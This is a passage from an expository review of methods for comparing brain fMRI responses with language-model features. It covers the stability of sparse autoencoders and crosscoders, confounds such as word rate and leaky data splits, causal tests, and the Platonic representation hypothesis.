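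A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports the same point. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatic labelling still gave some features high scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Stable planes and unstable directions

About 10% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. These features matter less to the LM's performance than the stable ones, since removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to next-word prediction, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their less frequent activation. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

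The individual features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but split it into different directions.

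This suggests that part of the instability comes from different runs describing the same representation in different ways. If a brain and an LM both represent emotion along several related dimensions, one run might divide them into "anger" and "sadness" and another into "intensity" and "unpleasantness". Both runs would find the same region that the two systems use, but different features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real LM.

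A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable feature strengths either. In the example with mood, time and size, an SAE that has all three of system A's directions in its dictionary and can use two features at once can reconstruct (1, 1) exactly with size alone or with mood plus time. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs.

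They also measured the problem on Pythia 160M, using SAEs with 40 active features per token. After they paired the features of two runs, the paired decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.81. But the features active on the same token overlapped by only 0.40 (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either), or about 23 of the 40. This instability matters for a crosscoder because researchers interpret a feature by the passages in which it is strongest, and those passages could change between runs even if the decoder vectors did not.

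### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on dictionary size. A larger dictionary may have several specific features in place of one general feature, a change researchers call splitting. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words that start with "L" that does not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature does.

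Absorption could hide a match with the brain. Suppose a voxel responds to all animals, but the LM's "animal" feature doesn't activate for lions, dogs and horses because each has its own feature. The voxel would match "animal" poorly, and a regression would need all four features to describe the voxel's simple response.

Feature splitting can change the proportion of features that are shared even when neither system has changed. Suppose a small dictionary has four features and one of them, or 25%, is shared. If a larger dictionary splits the shared feature into three, three of the six features are shared, or 50%. If it instead splits each of the other three in two, one of seven is shared, or 14%.

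### Remedies

Some remedies restrict which dictionaries an SAE can learn. In one nested design, the strongest few features must give a good reconstruction on their own, and the next ones refine it. The Matryoshka SAE that Lepori and colleagues used for brain prediction uses a similar idea. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 72% of the nested design's features were stable, compared with 52% for an ordinary TopK SAE, while the variance explained fell from 89% to 88%. SAEs with the older penalty on feature strength were even more stable, at 76–81%, but explained only 83–86% of the variance.

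Another proposal, by Fel and colleagues, restricts each decoder vector to a weighted average of real activation vectors. This makes dictionaries for image models more stable. The method would need care with brain scans, because an average of real scans can still contain scanner noise.

Nelson and colleagues tried to stabilise the feature strengths as well. They allowed negative strengths, so that one feature can cover both "cheerful" and "gloomy", and penalised overlap between features that are active together. They also gave the encoder several steps to choose features. On synthetic data, the three changes together raised the overlap of active features from 0.11 to nearly 1. On Pythia 160M, negative strengths alone raised it from 0.40 to 0.63, but adding the other two changes lowered it to 0.38. Success on synthetic data is therefore a poor guide to results on real activations.

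The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

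However, stability doesn't prove that a feature is real. Restricting the dictionary may make training runs agree only by ruling out the alternatives, and scanner noise in the data will reappear in every run. But a feature that doesn't recur across runs is poor evidence for a claim about a brain or a language model.

### An early warning from fMRI

Brain researchers met this problem long before crosscoders. Xu and Lafferty (2012), in *Conditional Sparse Coding and Grouped Multivariate Regression*, used scans of nine people who had each seen 60 concrete nouns. They wanted to predict 192 semantic properties of a noun from the scan. Instead of fitting a separate regression for each person, they learned a common dictionary of 20 entries. Each entry was a simple regression matrix, and each person's regression was a sparse weighted sum of entries:

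*B*ₚ = *a*ₚ₁*D*₁ + *a*ₚ₂*D*₂ + … + *a*ₚ₂₀*D*₂₀

Here *B*ₚ is the regression matrix for person *p*, the *D* matrices are the same for everyone, and most of the weights *a* are zero. Two people who use the same entries would seem to have similar brain responses.

When Xu and Lafferty held out two nouns and matched them to their scans, accuracy averaged 84% with the dictionary, compared with 79% for separate regressions and 50% for guessing. But the people who shared entries changed from run to run. In one run, person 3 shared entries mainly with person 7, and person 1 shared with nobody. In another, person 3 shared with person 5, and person 1 with persons 6 and 9. Xu and Lafferty thought the small sample might be responsible, and declined to infer which people were similar.

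The study's dictionary entries are regression matrices rather than features of activations, so the instability doesn't carry over directly to crosscoders. But the study shows that a dictionary can predict brain data well even when the pattern of sharing is arbitrary. The Brain-LM crosscoder's assignment of features to the brain, the LM or both could also be arbitrary, and its reconstruction scores can't rule that out.

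### What a voxel adds

Superposition in a neural network results from how the network stores its features, whereas a voxel mixes features because the scanner adds up the blood response to very many neurons. This adding up can destroy information. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel become more active for cheerful sentences and the other half for gloomy ones. If the two halves respond equally strongly, the voxel's signal is the same in both cases, and no dictionary can recover mood from that voxel.

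Voxels far outnumber the features in the crosscoder's dictionary, so their number is not the main obstacle. But neighbouring voxels carry similar signals, and noise hides weak differences between them. Longon and colleagues consider it impractical to train SAEs on brain data because there is too little of it. The Brain-LM crosscoder partly avoids this problem by learning from the LM at the same time, but its brain patterns still come from the limited brain data.

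Mixing also limits how well any single feature can match a voxel. Longon and colleagues calculate that a unit that mixes *n* independent features equally has a correlation of only 1/√*n* with each of them, or 0.58 for three features and 0.1 for a hundred. A voxel can therefore correlate weakly with an LM feature even if it contains neurons that respond to exactly that feature. For the same reason, "LM-specific" can mean at most that a feature is missing from the voxel signal, not from the brain.

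### What a count of shared features means

The 24% figure for shared features comes from a single crosscoder dictionary, with 1,024 features and 64 active at once. The SAE results suggest that another size or sparsity setting could change the figure considerably, though nobody has measured by how much. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, stability collapsed when 3% of the dictionary was active at once, and the crosscoder uses 6%. But their dictionary had 256 features for vectors of only 512 numbers, while the crosscoder's inputs are much longer. It is unclear whether the percentage of active features or the ratio of dictionary size to input length matters more.

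Even if every run gave 24%, the shared features might differ from run to run. The shuffled control doesn't address this, because every run could show the same contrast between 24% and 4% with different features.

Repeating the run would take little compute, since the crosscoder needs fewer than 3,000 training updates. Researchers could train it from ten seeds at several dictionary sizes, then match features by their decoder vectors for both systems and by their strengths on the test stories. They could also report how much of the repeatable brain response the shared features explain together, which depends less on feature splitting than the number of shared features does. Finding the places feature in most runs, with a balanced score and a similar cortical map, would be better evidence of something shared than any percentage from a single dictionary.

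## From shared features to similar representations: the argument and its premises

Researchers who find shared features may want to draw a larger conclusion, that brains and language models represent language alike. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The feature's strength follows both systems on text that played no part in training.
2. No simpler property of the stimulus, such as speech rate, explains the match.
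3. The feature is a unit that each system uses.
4. Two systems that use the same features represent language alike.

A feature can meet some of these and fail others. For example, one that tracks speech rate could meet the first and fail the second.

### Does the feature follow both systems?

The best evidence for a link between text and brain scans comes from encoding models. The sparse features that Lepori and colleagues took from an LM predicted brain responses to held-out sentences better than mismatched LM features did. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) fitted encoding models to eight runs of the *Little Prince* recordings and tested them on the ninth. Activations from BERT, a family of LMs that fill in missing words, predicted activity in language regions, in other parts of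 the cortex and in structures beneath it, for English, Chinese and French listeners. Those activations are dense, so the result doesn't concern individual features, but it shows that the link between text and scans isn't limited to English.

The evidence is weaker for the Brain-LM crosscoder. Each feature's strength is the sum of a brain term and an LM term, so it follows both systems partly by construction. The shuffled control doesn't resolve this, because it compares decoder lengths, which the crosscoder learns from the training stories.

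The tied weights make a direct test easy. For every moment in the 17 test stories, researchers could compute the strength of feature *i* once from the scan and once from the LM vector:

*b*ᵢ = *d*ᵢᴮ · *x*ᴮ and *l*ᵢ = *d*ᵢᴸ · *x*ᴸ

They could then correlate *b*ᵢ with *l*ᵢ over time. If the correlation for the places feature were clearly higher than with scans from a different story, the first premise would hold for that feature. A low correlation would be harder to interpret, because noise in the scans lowers it even when the brain responds to places.

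### Leaky data splits

The second premise, that nothing simpler explains the match, has caused more trouble. Much of the early case for brain-like language models came from a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models on three brain datasets and reported that GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended that work to more than 40 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*.

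Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned samples to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. To measure the effect, the reanalysis used a baseline that contains no information about words. It gives every sentence a vector that resembles those of its neighbours in the passage and is perpendicular to those of sentences in all other passages. If sentences 2 and 4 are in the training set and sentence 3 is in the test set, the baseline predicts the response to sentence 3 as roughly a blend of the responses to sentences 2 and 4.

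With random splits, this baseline did about as well as GPT-2 XL or better on all three datasets. In the data from people reading short passages, it accounted for over 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, sentences or stories, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but stayed above the baseline's.

The choice of split even changed which layers looked most like the brain. In the passage data, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with random splits, while the middle layers scored highest with proper splits. Across the 48 layers, scores from the two methods correlated at between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens.

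This problem affects some influential results but not the field as a whole. Of 28 studies on other datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one used random splits. 青木 and colleagues keep each story whole when they split their data, so this kind of leakage can't explain the crosscoder's scores.

### Position, word rate and static word vectors

Fixing the splits doesn't remove properties that affect both systems on new text. Hadidi and colleagues therefore built a second baseline from the position of each word or sentence and the number of words per sample. For the passage data they added GloVe, a set of static word vectors. They then asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success the baseline could account for. If *R*² is the share of variance that a set of features explains in held-out data, the answer is

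1 − (*R*²(baseline + LM) − *R*²(baseline)) / *R*²(LM)

Suppose the baseline explains 4% of the variance, the LM explains 5%, and the two together explain 5.5%. The LM adds 1.5 points to the baseline, which is 30% of the 5% it explains alone. The baseline accounts for the other 70%.

| Data | Baseline | Share of GPT-2 XL's prediction accounted for | Where GPT-2 XL adds significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
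| fMRI, 10 people reading passages | position, word rate, static vectors | over 85% | about 3.4% of voxels |
| ECoG, 5 people reading 52 sentences | position, word rate | over 80% | about 4.7% of electrodes |
| fMRI, 5 people hearing 8 stories | position, word rate | nearly 100% | none of 60 regions |

The last row is the least informative because GPT-2 XL explained almost nothing in those recordings and the formula becomes unstable when its denominator is near zero. Feghhi and colleagues found in their earlier analysis that the model predicted these recordings no better than chance.

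Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict. Earlier researchers had taken the success of untrained models as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. Another well-known result is that models that predict the next word better also predict the brain better. This result disappeared on these datasets when Hadidi and colleagues compared only models that use context.

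These percentages measure overlap, so the variance that both "position" and GPT-2 XL can explain might come from position itself or from something linguistic that changes with position. In the ECoG data, for example, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

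The baseline in the first row also includes word meaning, which few people would call a trivial confound. Feghhi and colleagues added the simple features one at a time, separately for the two experiments in the passage data. Sentence length and position accounted for 39% of GPT-2 XL's prediction in the first experiment and 61% in the second. Static word vectors raised these figures to 81% and 90%, so in the first experiment word meaning contributed about as much as length and position together. Adding word senses and syntax raised the figures to 90% and 98%.

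The percentages also don't carry over to the crosscoder's data. The three datasets are small, and with little data, a regression on thousands of LM activations overfits more than a regression on a few simple features. Feghhi and colleagues say complex features might have a much larger advantage on LeBel and colleagues' story recordings, which the crosscoder probably uses.

But long stories have their own confounds. According to Hadidi and colleagues, an earlier study by Antonello and colleagues found a positional signal in roughly the first 100 seconds of each story and excluded those scans from testing. LeBel and colleagues trim ten seconds of story, which would leave most of that signal in.

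Researchers could check a crosscoder feature for such confounds with a partial correlation. With *w* as the word rate and *r* as the correlation between two time courses, the part of the match between *b* and *l* that word rate doesn't explain is

(*r*(*b*,*l*) − *r*(*b*,*w*) · *r*(*l*,*w*)) / √((1 − *r*(*b*,*w*)²)(1 − *r*(*l*,*w*)²))

Suppose *b* has a correlation of 0.5 with word rate and *l* has one of 0.6. If the correlation between *b* and *l* is 0.30, their partial correlation controlling for word rate is zero, and the feature may be shared only because both systems respond to fast speech. If the correlation between them is 0.40, the partial correlation is 0.14, so some of the match remains.

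### Evidence that something linguistic remains

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2026) defends the link between LM activations and fMRI responses. The correlations hold with fewer dimensions and with a different similarity measure, and they are specific to models trained on human language. These results make it unlikely that just any sufficiently large set of numbers would correlate with fMRI responses in the same way.

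Parra also found that the correlations depend on positional encoding, the part of a transformer that supplies information about word order. This could be because the brain and the model both respond to how words combine, or because the correlations come from the position signals that Hadidi and colleagues describe. Repeating the analysis with position as a control would help to decide between these explanations.

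López-Cardona and colleagues review a study by Merlin and Toneva that addresses confounds more directly. Merlin and Toneva controlled for word-level information and for how well the model predicts the next word, and still found agreement between the language model and the brain in language regions.

Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, avoided stories altogether. They used scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in a sentence, in a cloud of related words and next to a picture. For each voxel they measured how consistently it responded to the same concept:

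*C* = ⅓ [*r*(*S*,*P*) + *r*(*S*,*W*) + *r*(*W*,*P*)]

Here *S*, *P* and *W* are the voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts in sentences, pictures and word clouds. All 15 models tested predicted voxels with a high *C* better than those with a low *C*, even in areas that respond only weakly to language. Speech rate and position in a story can't explain this, because nobody spoke and every item stayed on the screen for three seconds.

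The concept word appeared in bold in all three conditions, including next to the picture, so a voxel that responds to the printed word would also look consistent. Noise also lowers *C*, so voxels with a high *C* are easier for any model to predict. The result is still good evidence that LM activations and brain responses share some information about concepts, though part of the effect may come from participants reading the same word in every condition.

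### How much of the match is word meaning?

Yang and colleagues argue that much of the agreement comes from the meanings of individual words. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with FastText, another set of static word vectors. In all three languages, FastText predicted the scans as well as BERT or slightly better. BERT's layers also had similar scores, although their activations changed steadily from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the brain scores depend on information that every layer preserves, and word meaning is the obvious candidate.

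FastText and BERT differ in many ways besides context, so a comparison within BERT is more informative. In the English data, Yang and colleagues fitted one regression with both BERT's static starting vectors and its last layer. Context helped in only 46 of 416 brain regions (11%), where the last layer explained variance beyond what the starting vectors explained. The starting vectors explained no additional variance in any region.

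Other choices may have kept that number low. BERT received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, so it could not use earlier events in the story. Yang and colleagues also point out that the language of *The Little Prince* is simple. Hadidi and colleagues found that static vectors did worse than every contextual model on all three of their datasets, so the FastText result may not hold for other texts.

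Word meaning may not be the whole explanation either. The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, although BERT received only text. The timing of words probably contributed to those scores. Yang and colleagues checked one layer by averaging the words within each scan, which removes most information about word rate, but the scores fell only slightly.

Yang and colleagues' results support the second premise if it claims only that brains and LMs both respond to what words mean, but they are a reason to doubt it if the claim is about how words combine into sentences. The Brain-LM crosscoder is particularly likely to find features that depend on vocabulary because of its averaging. The places feature, for example, might depend only on words such as "island" and "restaurant". Researchers could test this by predicting the feature's strength from averaged static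 word vectors and checking how much remains unexplained.

### Information that can be read and information that is used

Suppose a small network has two activations. One tracks whether a sentence mentions a place, and the other tracks the sentence's length. A regression can decode both properties perfectly, but the network uses only the first to compute its output, so setting the length activation to zero doesn't change the output.

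The third premise requires that the brain and the model use the shared features, but so far almost all the evidence shows only that these features can be decoded. The problem is worse for the brain, because neurons receive signals from other neurons, not from voxels. A computer can decode a pattern over 90,000 voxels from scanner data, but the pattern may not correspond to anything that another part of the brain uses.

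The strongest support for this premise comes from experiments that change the model. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes LMs trained to predict brain activity badly while keeping their next-word prediction intact. Across more than 200 language tasks, these models did worse than closely matched models without that damage, especially on meaning and grammar. The researchers conclude that LMs need brain alignment to be linguistically competent. A more cautious reading is that the training removed information about meaning and grammar that both the tasks and the brain predictions depend on. On either reading, the LM was using some of the information it shares with the scans. If brain scores came only from sentence length and position, lowering those scores should not have harmed the models' grasp of meaning.

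This experiment changed the whole model, so it can't show that any single feature is a unit. Researchers could test the places feature by subtracting its LM decoder vector from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16. If the model uses the feature, its next-word predictions in passages about places should get worse, and by more than they do after removing a random direction of the same size. Researchers have already patched crosscoder features between two language models. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, published in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscientists should perturb models as biologists perturb laboratory organisms.

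There are fewer ways to test whether the brain uses a feature. Clinicians can pass a weak current through electrodes like those used for ECoG. If stimulating a site where the places feature is strong made descriptions of places harder to understand, but not descriptions of emotions, that would be evidence that the brain uses the feature. However, the current affects all the tissue around the electrode, where many features overlap, so the test would assess a region rather than a feature.

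In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024), Tuckute and colleagues used an LM to find sentences that would raise or lower activity in people's language regions. Guo and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that brains and LMs share representational structure. It is a harder test than predicting responses to an existing story, because the chosen sentences can break correlations that ordinary text contains. But Lepori and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that difficulty and predictability drive the strength of the response. An LM might therefore raise brain activity simply by choosing surprising sentences, so the second premise matters here too.

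Researchers could choose sentences in which the places feature has high or low LM strength, match them for length, speech rate and surprisal, and play them to a listener. If *b* rose with the LM strength, places or something closely tied to them would be causing the response. This would not show that the brain uses the response to understand the sentence, because the experiment manipulates the text, not the brain.

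No crosscoder result yet includes either kind of test. One practical reason is that the brain decoder vectors apply only to the voxels of participant UTS03, so testing new sentences would require scanning that participant again. Another is that the crosscoder learned from averaged activations, so it isn't obvious at which tokens to change the LM's activations. Researchers should also first check that a feature reappears when the crosscoder is trained again, because there is little point in intervening on one that might not.

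### Two devices that track word frequency

Even if a brain and an LM use the same feature, we need a further argument to conclude that they represent language alike. For example, two devices could each report how common a word is. The first counts every word it receives. If "valley" appears 20 times in a million words, the device reports 20 per million. The second looks words up in a printed table, which also gives 20 per million for "valley". Both devices use this number to set how long they pause on a word.

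The two devices give nearly identical reports on ordinary stories. If researchers trained a crosscoder on recordings from both, it would find a shared feature for word frequency with balanced decoder lengths. The feature would track both devices on new text, and changing it would change the behaviour of both, so the first three premises would hold.

Now both devices are given a 1,000-word story in which "valley" occurs 30 times. The counter has now counted the word 50 times in 1,001,000 words, so its output rises to about 50 per million. The table still gives 20. The feature was the same in all the recordings, but the devices obtained it differently, and only an unusual story reveals the difference.

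A defender of the fourth premise can answer that the devices do represent frequency alike, because both carry the same information and use it in the same way. On this view, how they obtained it is a question about processing. This is a reasonable use of the word "represent", and much of the evidence can support a claim of that kind. But the claim is much weaker than many readers would assume. It doesn't imply that the two systems learn in the same way, compute the feature in the same way or respond alike to unusual text. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish predictive correspondence from computational equivalence, and claim only predictive correspondence for LMs and brains.

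A test can require more than a match on single features without requiring identical computations. *Only Brains Align with Brains* applies such a test to vision, on the principle that a model that matches one brain region should also reproduce that region's pattern of similarity to all the other regions. These patterns are very stable from person to person, yet even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them, and models that match a region equally well can differ sharply on this test. For language, one could similarly test whether the places feature has the same relations to other features, such as those for travel or memory, in the brain as in the LM.

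*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that vision researchers understood the order of processing stages in the visual system well enough to compare it with the layers of a network. Language researchers don't understand the stages of language processing well enough to do the same, so they have no agreed criterion for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial match.

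The same dispute has arisen over behaviour. One group of researchers found that the number of "reasoning" tokens a model produces on a problem predicts how long people take to solve it, and concluded that people and models reason in similar ways. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats a correlation as causal. Hard problems could slow people and models down for different reasons.

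### Convergence or by-product

The fourth premise would be more convincing if there were a reason to expect brains and LMs to arrive at the same representation. Huh and colleagues proposed one in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, images, texts and sounds are all partial traces of one world, and neural networks' internal representations converge on a common statistical model of it as the networks grow and improve. Brains have to make sense of the same world, so they might share that model.

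López-Cardona and colleagues used their review of 25 fMRI studies to test this. If the hypothesis is right, larger models and models trained on more varied tasks should match the brain better. They conclude that the evidence supports it on the whole, and several studies found that larger models gave better predictions. But one study in the review found that this advantage shrank or reversed after controlling for the longer activation vectors of larger models. Another reported that training models to follow instructions improved the match by 6% on average, but a third found no benefit when it compared models of the same size. Hadidi and colleagues list the study behind the 6% figure among those that used random splits, so that figure needs checking.

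Results from models at different stages of training also fit the hypothesis poorly. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) compares models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training. Agreement with the brain's language network followed the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving. If the agreement came from a shared model of the world, one would expect it to grow with world knowledge. AlKhamissi (2025) reports that better next-word prediction was associated with better brain alignment over the first 2 billion tokens of training, but that the link weakened later. However, the language network may be the wrong place to look for world knowledge, since other brain regions may handle much of it.

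In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth offer a different explanation. As Guo and colleagues summarise it, brains and LMs have similar representations because they share a space of features, not because they share a goal such as predicting the next word. An LM trained on enough varied text will learn many properties of language, and some of these will also affect the brain. The overlap is then a by-product of learning from rich data. This explanation needs fewer assumptions, and it doesn't imply that the two systems will become more alike as models improve.

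Guo and colleagues provide a test case by comparing LLaMA-2-7B, trained mostly on English, with Baichuan2-7B, which has the same size and design but was trained mostly on Chinese. The table gives both models' scores for the *Little Prince* listeners as a fraction of the noise ceiling.

| Model | Training text | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | about 90% English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
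| Baichuan2-7B | about 55% Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | many languages | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Each group of listeners was scanned at a different site, but that can't explain the reversal, because both models were used to predict the same scans. However, the evidence for the reversal comes from a single pair of models, which may also differ in the quality of their training text.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple form of the Platonic hypothesis. The two models learned about the same world, yet each matches listeners of its own main language much better. A defender could reply that the hypothesis concerns competent models, and that LLaMA-2 isn't competent in Chinese. XLM-R's even scores fit that reply, but they fit the by-product explanation equally well, because a model trained on many languages has had the chance to learn useful features for all of them.

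The result also limits what a crosscoder can show. If 青木 and colleagues had used an LM trained on little English text, the same listener and stories would probably have produced fewer shared features. The 24% figure therefore describes one listener paired with one model, and it depends partly on that model's training data. Researchers could measure this dependence by training crosscoders on the same Chinese recordings, once with LLaMA-2 and once with Baichuan2, and checking which shared features appear with both.
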